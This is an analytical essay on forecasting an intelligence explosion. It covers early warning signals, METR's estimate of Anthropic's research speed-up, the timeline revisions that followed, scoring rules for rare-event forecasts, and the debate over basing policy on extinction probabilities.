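Even when the theory applies, the warning signs may take too long to appear. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) studied the collapse of honeybee colonies in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*. In their simulations, rising variance and autocorrelation became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days of data. One year of data gave no lasting signal, however often they sampled.

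They then analysed temperatures from ten real hives, five of which had severe mite infestations and eventually collapsed. They scored each indicator by the probability that it ranks a collapsing colony more at risk than a surviving one, so guessing scores 0.5. Variance scored 0.32 with daily data and 0.53 with readings every 20 minutes, and autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. Both often rose in healthy colonies too. A fall in average temperature did better, at 0.57 and 0.66, although ten hives are too few for precise scores.

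In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) measured the trade-off between missed events and false alarms. They used data from a simulated population under growing environmental stress, water fleas in a laboratory, and an Antarctic ice core covering the start of an ice age. For each dataset, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point, then simulated 500 new datasets from each model. They then compared rising variance as a warning sign with a direct test of which model fitted better.

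| Record | Observations | Transitions caught at 5% false alarms: variance | Model test | False alarms when catching 90% of transitions: variance | Model test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

An alarm that went off at random 5% of the time would catch 5% of transitions, so in two of the three cases rising variance was practically useless. These are also best-case results, because the simulated systems followed the theory behind the warning signs. The model test did much better in most comparisons, but it had the advantage of a built-in description of what an approaching transition looks like.

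Past successes can make warning signs look more reliable than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) points out that some systems collapse by chance, without moving closer to a tipping point. The random fluctuation that ends in collapse can itself raise variance and autocorrelation, so researchers who examine only systems that collapsed may find warning signs that would not have predicted anything. The results also depend on the analyst's choices, such as how long a period to use when calculating the variance. Researchers can tune these choices when they have enough earlier cases, as *Early warning signals* (2013) notes, but forecasters of an intelligence explosion don't have enough.

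False alarms may be worth accepting if missing a catastrophe would cost much more. But for an intelligence explosion it is doubtful whether critical slowing down would occur at all. The feedback law provides a way to check. Suppose research input is X × A^s, where X stands for people and chips and grows at a steady rate x, and s measures how strongly better software increases research input. The growth rate of software quality, g, then changes according to

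(1/g) × dg/dt = λx − (β − λs) × g

As long as λs is below β, growth settles at the rate λx/(β − λs). Automation raises s towards the threshold β/λ, where progress becomes self-accelerating. The settled growth rate rises without limit as s approaches this threshold. It is twice its value at s = 0 when s is halfway there, and ten times that value when s is 90% of the way. Small disturbances fade at the rate λx, which doesn't depend on s, so they fade just as quickly near the threshold.

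Someone monitoring for slower recovery would therefore see nothing unusual in this model, even just below the threshold. The growth rate would be a better indicator, much as average temperature was for the hives, but it would still be ambiguous because faster growth in staff or chips would also raise it.

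## From a measured speed-up to a forecast date

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate of how fast one company, Anthropic, was improving its AI models. Within a week, a group of forecasters had used it to bring their dates for automated AI research forward by about a year or more. Most of the steps between the measurement and the new dates are public, so readers can see how much of each date comes from the data.

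### What METR measured

METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they did not test the unreleased models themselves.

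The main public evidence for a speed-up is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. In METR's central analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR dated unreleased models by the day most employees could use them. Without these models, the data also fit a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no lasting change in pace, as Mowshowitz points out.

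The confidence interval covers only the error in each model's score. An index has no natural unit, so METR also had to assume how difficulty is distributed across tasks, which determines whether ten points near the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points lower down. Other assumptions give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

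The measured speed-up also depends on the baseline. Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which may make the later pace look more impressive than it was. The company's safety policy instead sets its threshold at twice the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed that threshold. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. With an estimate this close to 2, it is hard to say whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

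METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors played a large part in late 2025. The 80% figure is the least well-supported number in the forecast. One researcher at Anthropic named hiring as probably the biggest factor, and staff there had no consensus on AI's share.

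Outsiders can't check the guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for people who saw all of it. An outside forecaster therefore updates mostly on the judgement of a small team, which was not unanimous, and has to consider how often such a team would be wrong.

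### From twice as fast to 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* timelines model, took up the estimate five days later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, first separated out AI's contribution. Speed-ups multiply, so it is natural to take AI's 80% share on a logarithmic scale:

AI-driven factor = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

This agrees with the 1.7 they use. The same formula gives 1.2 for a total speed-up of 1.3 and 2.4 for a total of 3. AI's share matters about as much as the total. If AI accounts for only half of the speed-up, its factor is 1.7 for a total of 3 and 1.4 for a total of 2.

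They forecast the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's assessment was the largest single reason for the change.

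They reached these dates by several methods:

| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
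| The group's full model, restricted to runs with a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely heavily on data from the same company, Anthropic, over roughly the same year. An error in Anthropic's figures could move several of the dates together.

The last method is a form of Bayesian updating. The model draws its parameters from a prior and simulates many futures. The forecasters discard every future whose pace in November 2026 doesn't match the measured one, and the dates in the remaining futures form the posterior. But a pace that high had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. The new forecast therefore rests on a small set of runs with unusual parameters, which come from a part of the prior that nobody had much reason to examine.

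A result this improbable is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster had been 90% confident in a model that gave the observed pace a 4% chance, and had assigned the other 10% to some other process that gave it a 30% chance. After the observation, the probability of the other process would rise to 0.030/(0.036 + 0.030), or about 45%. Restricting the model's runs can't account for this change, because every run comes from the same model. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons the model had been wrong, including structural faults, but reached no strong conclusions.

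The forecasters also tried adding a second observation, an AI-driven factor of 1.2 in May 2026, and the forecast moved later. Most runs that reached 1.7 in November had been accelerating faster than a rise from 1.2 would imply. The forecast date depends on how quickly the speed-up is growing, but METR's estimate mainly measures its current size, so when the forecasters supply only the November figure, the growth rate comes from the model's prior.

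### How far the date moves within METR's range

The February 2027 date assumes a factor of 1.7. A rougher calculation, which builds on Cotra's reasoning, shows how much other values in METR's range would change that date.

Progress in capability comes partly from better software and partly from more training compute. If each normally supplies half, and AI speeds up only the software half, then for overall progress to be f times as fast, software progress must be 2f − 1 times as fast. Software progress depends on both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, in a Cobb–Douglas relationship, and the compute for experiments is unchanged, AI must make the researchers (2f − 1)² times as fast.

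We also assume that AI's contribution was negligible in October 2025 and that the researchers' speed-up has grown at a constant proportional rate since then. The last column gives the date when the speed-up would reach 100×, an arbitrary stand-in for a superhuman AI researcher.

| Total speed-up | AI-driven factor | Software progress | Researchers' speed-up | Reaches a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
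| 1.3× | 1.2 | 1.5× | 2.2× | Late 2031 |
| 2× | 1.7 | 2.5× | 6.2× | May 2028 |
| 3× | 2.4 | 3.8× | 15× | July 2027 |

All three totals are within the range that wouldn't have surprised METR, yet the dates they give for the same milestone span more than four years. Much of this spread comes from the squaring step, which turns a twofold difference in the AI-driven factor into a nearly sevenfold difference in the speed-up of researchers. These dates are not forecasts, because they leave out the feedback from faster research to better AI, which would make them earlier, and diminishing returns, which would make them later.

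Cotra starts from a doubling due to AI, allows for ideas getting harder to find, and arrives at a roughly tenfold speed-up for researchers. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model sped them up about twelvefold on average. The match is encouraging, but METR regards the polls as very loose evidence. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers about their own productivity.

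### Why the same estimate moved people differently

Some readers revised their forecasts dramatically after METR's assessment, while Mowshowitz made only minor changes and was surprised that others were surprised. Bayes' rule allows both reactions. Its odds form multiplies the prior odds on a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

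One hypothesis is that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of at least 1.5. With invented likelihood ratios of 5 and 2, its probability changes as follows.

| Before | After, with a ratio of 5 | After, with a ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 36% | 18% |
| 50% | 83% | 67% |
| 90% | 98% | 95% |

Mowshowitz was near the bottom of the table. He had already believed the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, which put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more six weeks before METR's assessment. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by only 1.15 to 1.3 times, so the same evidence could change his forecast more.

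The weaknesses in METR's data lower the likelihood ratio because each could have led METR to find a doubling even if AI contributed little. Anthropic could have had an unusually good year after an unusually slow one. One year is also a short time to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a jump caused by a single new technique. By April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Acceleration therefore does not have to come from automated research. With the 1.4 figure for all developers and the same 80% share, AI's factor would be 1.3, at the top of the range Greenblatt had expected.

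A forecaster who gave the hypothesis a 4% chance would need a likelihood ratio of 24 to reach even odds. That seems too high for evidence with these problems, unless one strongly trusts METR's reading of the redacted material. But the AI Futures Project's figure of less than 4% came from its model, and the forecasters' overall beliefs may have been less confident. If they already suspected that the model was too conservative, a large revision is easier to justify.

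### Later dates

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz thought the revisions went in the right direction but worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Mowshowitz also asked whether they were really so sensitive to a particular set of points on the AECI graph.

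Ege Erdil, whose work with colleagues had put the returns to research effort in computer chess slightly below 1, expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The disagreement with the AI Futures Project is large, but smaller than a comparison of 2027 with 2040 suggests, because full automation is a more demanding milestone than automated AI research and because Erdil sees a serious chance of an explosion within a few years.

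One can accept METR's doubling and still expect a date like Erdil's. If r is below 1, or if experiments need compute that better researchers can't replace, a company could double its pace once and then struggle to double it again. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks, and the forecasts for full automation require much more than a year without an obvious obstacle.

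In September 2026, Ramez Naam objected that the gap between METR-style time horizons and the tasks AI systems complete in actual work is wide and growing. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how it relates to capability in the wider world. If the gap keeps growing, the pace of benchmark progress could double while progress on real work speeds up much less.

Doubts about AI's ability to do messy work are a stronger objection to the forecast date than to the measured speed-up. AI could speed up the easily checked parts of research without being good at messy work, but replacing every researcher would also require it to decide which experiments are worth running. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though staff described early signs of such contributions.

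### Indicators that would lengthen the record

Forecasters outside the companies see a few summary figures, whereas the ideal observer in Li and colleagues' detection test sees every improvement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies, governments or independent groups could track. The paper emphasizes that no single metric corresponds perfectly to automation or its effects, so they work best together. The metrics below are the most relevant to the pace of research.

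| Indicator | What it would show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI could do parts of the work | Vague goals, long projects and coordination; scores also stop being informative near the maximum |
| Trials of AI, human and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Comparisons over time, because the human participants differ |
| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | The pace of software progress | Whether AI caused it |
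| Researchers' use of time | Which tasks people have handed over | The value of the work |
| Compute's share of research spending | A shift from people to machines | Whether the money went to AI researchers or to larger experiments |
| Number of researchers | Whether AI is replacing staff | Gains at companies that keep hiring |

Randomised trials should give the clearest evidence of cause, but widespread use of AI has made them harder to run. METR's first trial, with data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers 20% slower. METR began a larger trial that August. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The sample probably left out the people who benefited most, so the trial probably underestimated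 the speed-up. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

The companies' own figures are more plentiful but measure the speed-up less directly. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Neither figure measures how much the code improved the models.

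A closer measure is the proportion of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report in their later paper on an intelligence explosion that this proportion rose at Anthropic from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A straight line through the two figures reaches 90% in September 2027. An S-shaped logistic curve, which slows down as it nears 100%, reaches 90% at about the end of 2026, and an exponential does so in October 2026. None of the three curves can show whether the remaining work is harder than the work AI has already taken over.

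OpenAI and Google have described using AI in almost all of their technical work, but these descriptions include no quantity that a forecaster could extrapolate. Companies may also leave out weak results or treat strong ones as trade secrets. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. Publishing only totals would protect individual companies but could hide an acceleration at just one of them.

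Repeating METR's assessment every few months, at several companies and with a baseline chosen in advance, would add the most useful data for forecasting when an explosion might happen. Even one more observation changed the AI Futures Project's forecast, because it gave the model some information about how fast the speed-up was growing. Repeated assessments would depend on the companies' continued cooperation, and METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

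## Checking forecasts of an event that happens at most once

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 50% and another puts it at 20%. If an explosion happens, that outcome was 2.5 times as probable on the first forecast as on the second. If none happens, that outcome was 1.6 times as probable on the second as on the first. Neither result should much change the mind of someone who already trusted one of the forecasters. One day's weather is equally weak evidence about a weather forecaster, but weather forecasts can be checked every day.

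### How to score a probability

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. For example, it should rain on 70% of the days for which the forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain. A calibrated forecaster can still lack skill. Someone who forecasts the long-run average chance of rain every day is calibrated but can't tell wet days from dry ones.

Scoring rules reward both abilities. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, use the two most common ones. If f is the forecast probability, and x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

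Brier score = (f − x)²

logarithmic score = −ln f if the event happens, −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't

Lower scores are better under both rules.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.3 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 0.01% | 1.00 | 0.00000001 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |

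Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. For the Brier score, someone who believes the probability is p and reports f expects a score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when f equals p.

The scoring rules differ most on rare events. If such an event happens, the Brier score barely separates a forecaster who said 1% from one who said 0.01%, while the log score penalizes the second forecaster twice as much. A forecaster who said zero gets an infinitely bad log score, which no later forecasts can offset.

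### Seventy-three quiet periods

Now suppose that one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance in every period and another gives it 5%. After n periods without the event, the record is (0.99/0.95)^n times as probable on the first forecast. For this ratio to reach 20 to 1,

n = ln 20 / ln(0.99/0.95) = 2.996 / 0.0412 ≈ 73

If each period is a year, it takes 73 years to get fairly strong evidence about a fivefold disagreement. The log score gives the same answer, because the difference in total scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The second forecaster loses 0.0412 more than the first in each quiet period.

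Even if the first forecaster is right, there is a 52% chance that the event happens before 73 quiet periods have passed. If the event can happen only once, no record can favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1. An event in the first period would favour the second forecaster's 5% forecast by only 5 to 1, and every quiet period before the event lowers that ratio.

The calculation also assumes that the periods are independent and that both forecasters keep their probabilities fixed. Forecasters of an intelligence explosion change theirs as AI improves, so each new forecast gets even less testing.

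### Testing forecasters on other rare events

One way around the shortage is to judge forecasters by how well they predict other things. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that this can work for small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G reports it unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%, and so overestimates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand.

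F and G forecast separate sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score. G's habit affects only one event in a hundred and worsens G's average score only slightly even on those events, so luck on the other events hides its effect.

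That number is so large mostly because F and G are given different questions. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on the rare events, since luck on the other questions affects both equally. A similar calculation then gives roughly a hundred thousand questions under either rule, about a thousand of which have true probabilities below 1%. A tournament could ask only those thousand.

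So with enough questions about rare events, people can detect a habit of overestimating small risks. But a thousand questions is still a lot, and the result would only help if skill on those questions carried over to an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point with an example: a forecaster's excellent record on elections gives nobody a reason to believe their prediction, made without evidence, that aliens will land within a year.

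### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Most studies of forecasting skill cover a few years at most. Tetlock and colleagues could study longer forecasts because Philip Tetlock had asked specialists and generalists in 1988 and 1997 for probabilities over 5, 10 and 25 years. One set of questions was about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. The other, asked only in 1997, was about changes to national borders, including secessions. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

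Specialists did better than non-specialists on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They also beat a rule that gave every country the true average rate, which nobody could have known in advance. When specialists put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. But on borders, specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, a difference that could be due to chance. Errors in the border forecasts also grew about 2.5 times as fast with the length of the forecast as errors in the nuclear forecasts.

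This is some evidence that experts can forecast far ahead with some skill, at least where they understand what drives events. However, only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues had also picked slow-moving questions to give the forecasters a fair chance, and the period turned out to be calm.

The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war, a closer match to an intelligence explosion because none had happened since 1945. Proliferation specialists gave it an average 5% chance within ten years, and the others gave it 13%. None happened, so the specialists got the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, and the specialists' penalty would have been even heavier under the log score.

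A single event would therefore have reversed the ranking without any change in the forecasts or the reasoning behind them. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the log score for catastrophic risks because it gives forecasters a strong reason not to dismiss such risks. Even with that score, there would still be too few observations to rank forecasters reliably.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

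The largest attempt to apply these methods to human extinction ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. They answered dozens of short-run forecasting questions, estimated risks up to 2100, and tried to persuade one another.

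Nobody can pay a forecaster for being right about extinction in 2100, so the tournament paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. Rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts, known as reciprocal scoring, has worked about as well as ordinary scoring in some other settings, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. It works if careful thought brings everyone closer to the truth and forecasters have no easier way to guess what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either condition holds here, because there is little evidence to think about and future participants can simply copy this tournament's published medians.

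The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI, with medians of 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters on extinction caused by AI. Forecasters within each group also disagreed, and the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

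Few participants changed their minds, even though they had months of discussion and were offered money for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing clues about a distant future, but less so if people look for confirming evidence once the risk of an embarrassing result is remote. In support, they cite their finding that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

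The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. In a related survey of the public, people gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested this.

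### What the short-run questions showed

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
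| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results aren't independent, because faster progress in AI than people expected would raise all of them together. If they amount to a single surprise, they are roughly 2 to 4 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If they were independent, the ratio would be about 65.

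Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or improbable events that didn't happen. A rule that never predicts anything unusual does well in such a period, for the same reason that the specialists did well on nuclear war.

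The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about existential risk. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters held similar views about the long run, so a reader can't use the scores to choose between 3% and 0.38%. The result doesn't prove that short-run skill fails to carry over to long-run forecasts.

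The AI questions are more relevant to an intelligence explosion than the other 34 because they concern the pace of the same technology. The experts' better record on them is a modest reason to trust the experts more on how fast AI will improve. It is a weaker reason to trust them more on whether AI research would accelerate itself, since an expert could foresee AI's high scores in mathematics and still be wrong about r.

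More forecasts can be checked in 2030, including those on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

### What revisions can reveal

Readers can start checking a forecaster before the event by watching how the forecasts change. Someone who gives an explosion a 30% chance today, but is sure they will say 40% next month, already has a reason to say 40%. More generally, a coherent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Their forecasts should therefore have no predictable drift. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale.

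A forecaster who keeps revising in one direction may be reacting too slowly to the evidence. The simplest test counts upward and downward revisions. If the two are equally likely and the revisions are independent, the probability of five in a row in a direction the reader chose beforehand is 1/32, or about 3%. If the reader didn't choose a direction, six in a row either way have the same probability.

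Real forecasters with a bias sometimes revise against it, which makes the bias harder to detect. Suppose that 70% of a forecaster's revisions go in one direction. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate then needs about 37 revisions for an 80% chance of detecting the bias, which takes about nine years at one revision per quarter. If only 60% go in one direction, the test needs about 150 revisions.

Counting how often a forecast moves up or down can also mislead, because coherence restricts the average move, not how many moves go in each direction. A long run of small revisions in one direction can be correct, since a forecaster waiting for a rare event should lower the probability a little in each quiet period and raise it sharply if the event begins. In the model by Li and colleagues, the expected date of an explosion moves later while nothing happens and jumps earlier with each improvement.

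The size of a rise gives a better test. For a coherent forecaster, the chance that a forecast of 5% ever rises to 50% is at most 10%, because a higher chance would make the average of the later forecasts exceed 5%. This limit holds however many revisions the forecaster makes. One such rise is only weak evidence of a mistake, since it can happen to up to one in ten coherent forecasters.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) develops a test for whether people change their minds too much or too little. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability. If a coherent forecaster starts at probability p and eventually learns the answer, expected total movement equals p(1 − p). For a starting probability of 50%, this is 0.25, and total movement above 2.69 rejects coherence with 95% confidence. A change of ten percentage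 points adds only 0.01, so a forecaster making changes of that size would need 270 revisions to exceed the limit.

Augenblick and Rabin recommend a more sensitive version of the test for larger collections of forecasts, but only when total movement is at least 3. They applied it to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than three thousand people, and found about 20% more movement than coherent updating would produce. But they didn't design the test to detect drift in one direction, and it can never reject a single sequence of very small changes.

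They also proved that nobody can reject coherence from a series of expected values alone, because any series is probable under some process. This is a problem for AI forecasts, which people often publish as a single date. A five-year shift might be far too large for someone who was nearly certain of the original date, but ordinary for someone whose forecast covered half a century. Publishing the whole distribution would let readers tell these cases apart.

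Even clear drift doesn't show that the forecaster updated irrationally. Molavi (2021), in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, gives the example of people who start at 50% and always become more confident, some moving to 80% and the rest to 100%. They could all be following Bayes' rule if they had assigned a probability of about 44% to a third kind of evidence, which would have lowered their estimate but never came. The error would then be in their model of the evidence rather than in their updating, but it would still matter to someone deciding whether to rely on the forecasts.

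In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey of methods published by the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that the median AGI date on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A shift that large suggests that the early forecasts rested on a poor model of AI progress. It is much weaker evidence than a thousand independent failures would be, because the forecasters were all reacting to the same new systems. It also doesn't show that the next shift will be towards an earlier date. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030, and the group's dates moved earlier again during 2026.

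### Should governments use these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They argue that a state owes a justification to people whose freedom it restricts, and that a forecaster can provide one in only three ways.

The first is induction from past cases. It works for car insurance, where estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer counts. They see no suitable reference class for extinction by AI, and they think comparisons with extinct animals or the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people would lose control of a superintelligent system.

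The second is deduction from a theory. Asteroids are their example of a risk where this works. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use a physical model to extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. No comparable theory connects AI progress to extinction, and models that start from the computing power of the human brain don't cover loss of control.

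That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point out that the forecasts of a fairly worried expert and a fairly unworried superforecaster in the tournament differed by at least a factor of 100. A good track record might justify trusting one of these forecasters, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no relevant track record exists. They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks or to take up forecasting.

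They give one further reason that seems weaker. They say an uncertain forecaster will report something near the top of their range because the log score penalizes low forecasts so severely. But if someone is 90% sure that a risk is one in a million and 10% sure that it is 1%, the probability of the event is about 0.1%, a thousand times the more likely value. Reporting 0.1% correctly averages the two possibilities, and it also gives the best expected Brier score.

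The best reply to the whole argument is that a government has to act on the risk or not, and either choice treats the risk as large enough to act on or too small. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost 200 units. The measure is worth the money on average if the catastrophe's probability is above 1%. A government that rejects the measure because the probability is too uncertain makes the same choice as one that is confident the probability is below 1%.

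Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay commented that this is also a claim about probabilities, with no better reference class than the claims they reject.

They could answer that governments need not maximise expected value. In their view, whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has the burden of proof, and governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. This principle is reasonable for choosing among cheap measures, but it is harder to defend for a measure that is worthwhile only if the risk is real, because the people exposed to that risk also have a claim to the government's protection.

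The reply shows that policymakers can't avoid using probabilities, but not that the available ones are reliable. In the example, the measure is justified at the experts' median of 3% but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%, and we can't yet use a scoring rule to determine which group to believe. If the measure cost a hundredth as much, the threshold would be 0.01% and the measure would be justified at both medians. Because the disagreement matters only for some decisions, a government should work out the threshold before asking for a more precise forecast.

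Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of nearer milestones if the outcome is clear and meaningful. They agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that machines would reach parity with human intelligence before 2040, but only because the question defined parity as performance in exams. An intelligence explosion falls between such milestones and extinction because it has no precedent but would have measurable early stages, such as a rising share of automated research, on which forecasters could build a track record.

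### What the field still lacks

Sarma and colleagues found few of the tools that mature forecasting fields rely on. Language models drafted their survey, and RAND researchers directed and checked the work. No AGI forecast has come true or failed in a way that would allow scoring. AI researchers know the technology but mostly have no record as forecasters, while skilled forecasters often lack technical knowledge, and nobody has evidence about how to weight the two groups. The survey cites an analysis of 95 older predictions in which experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

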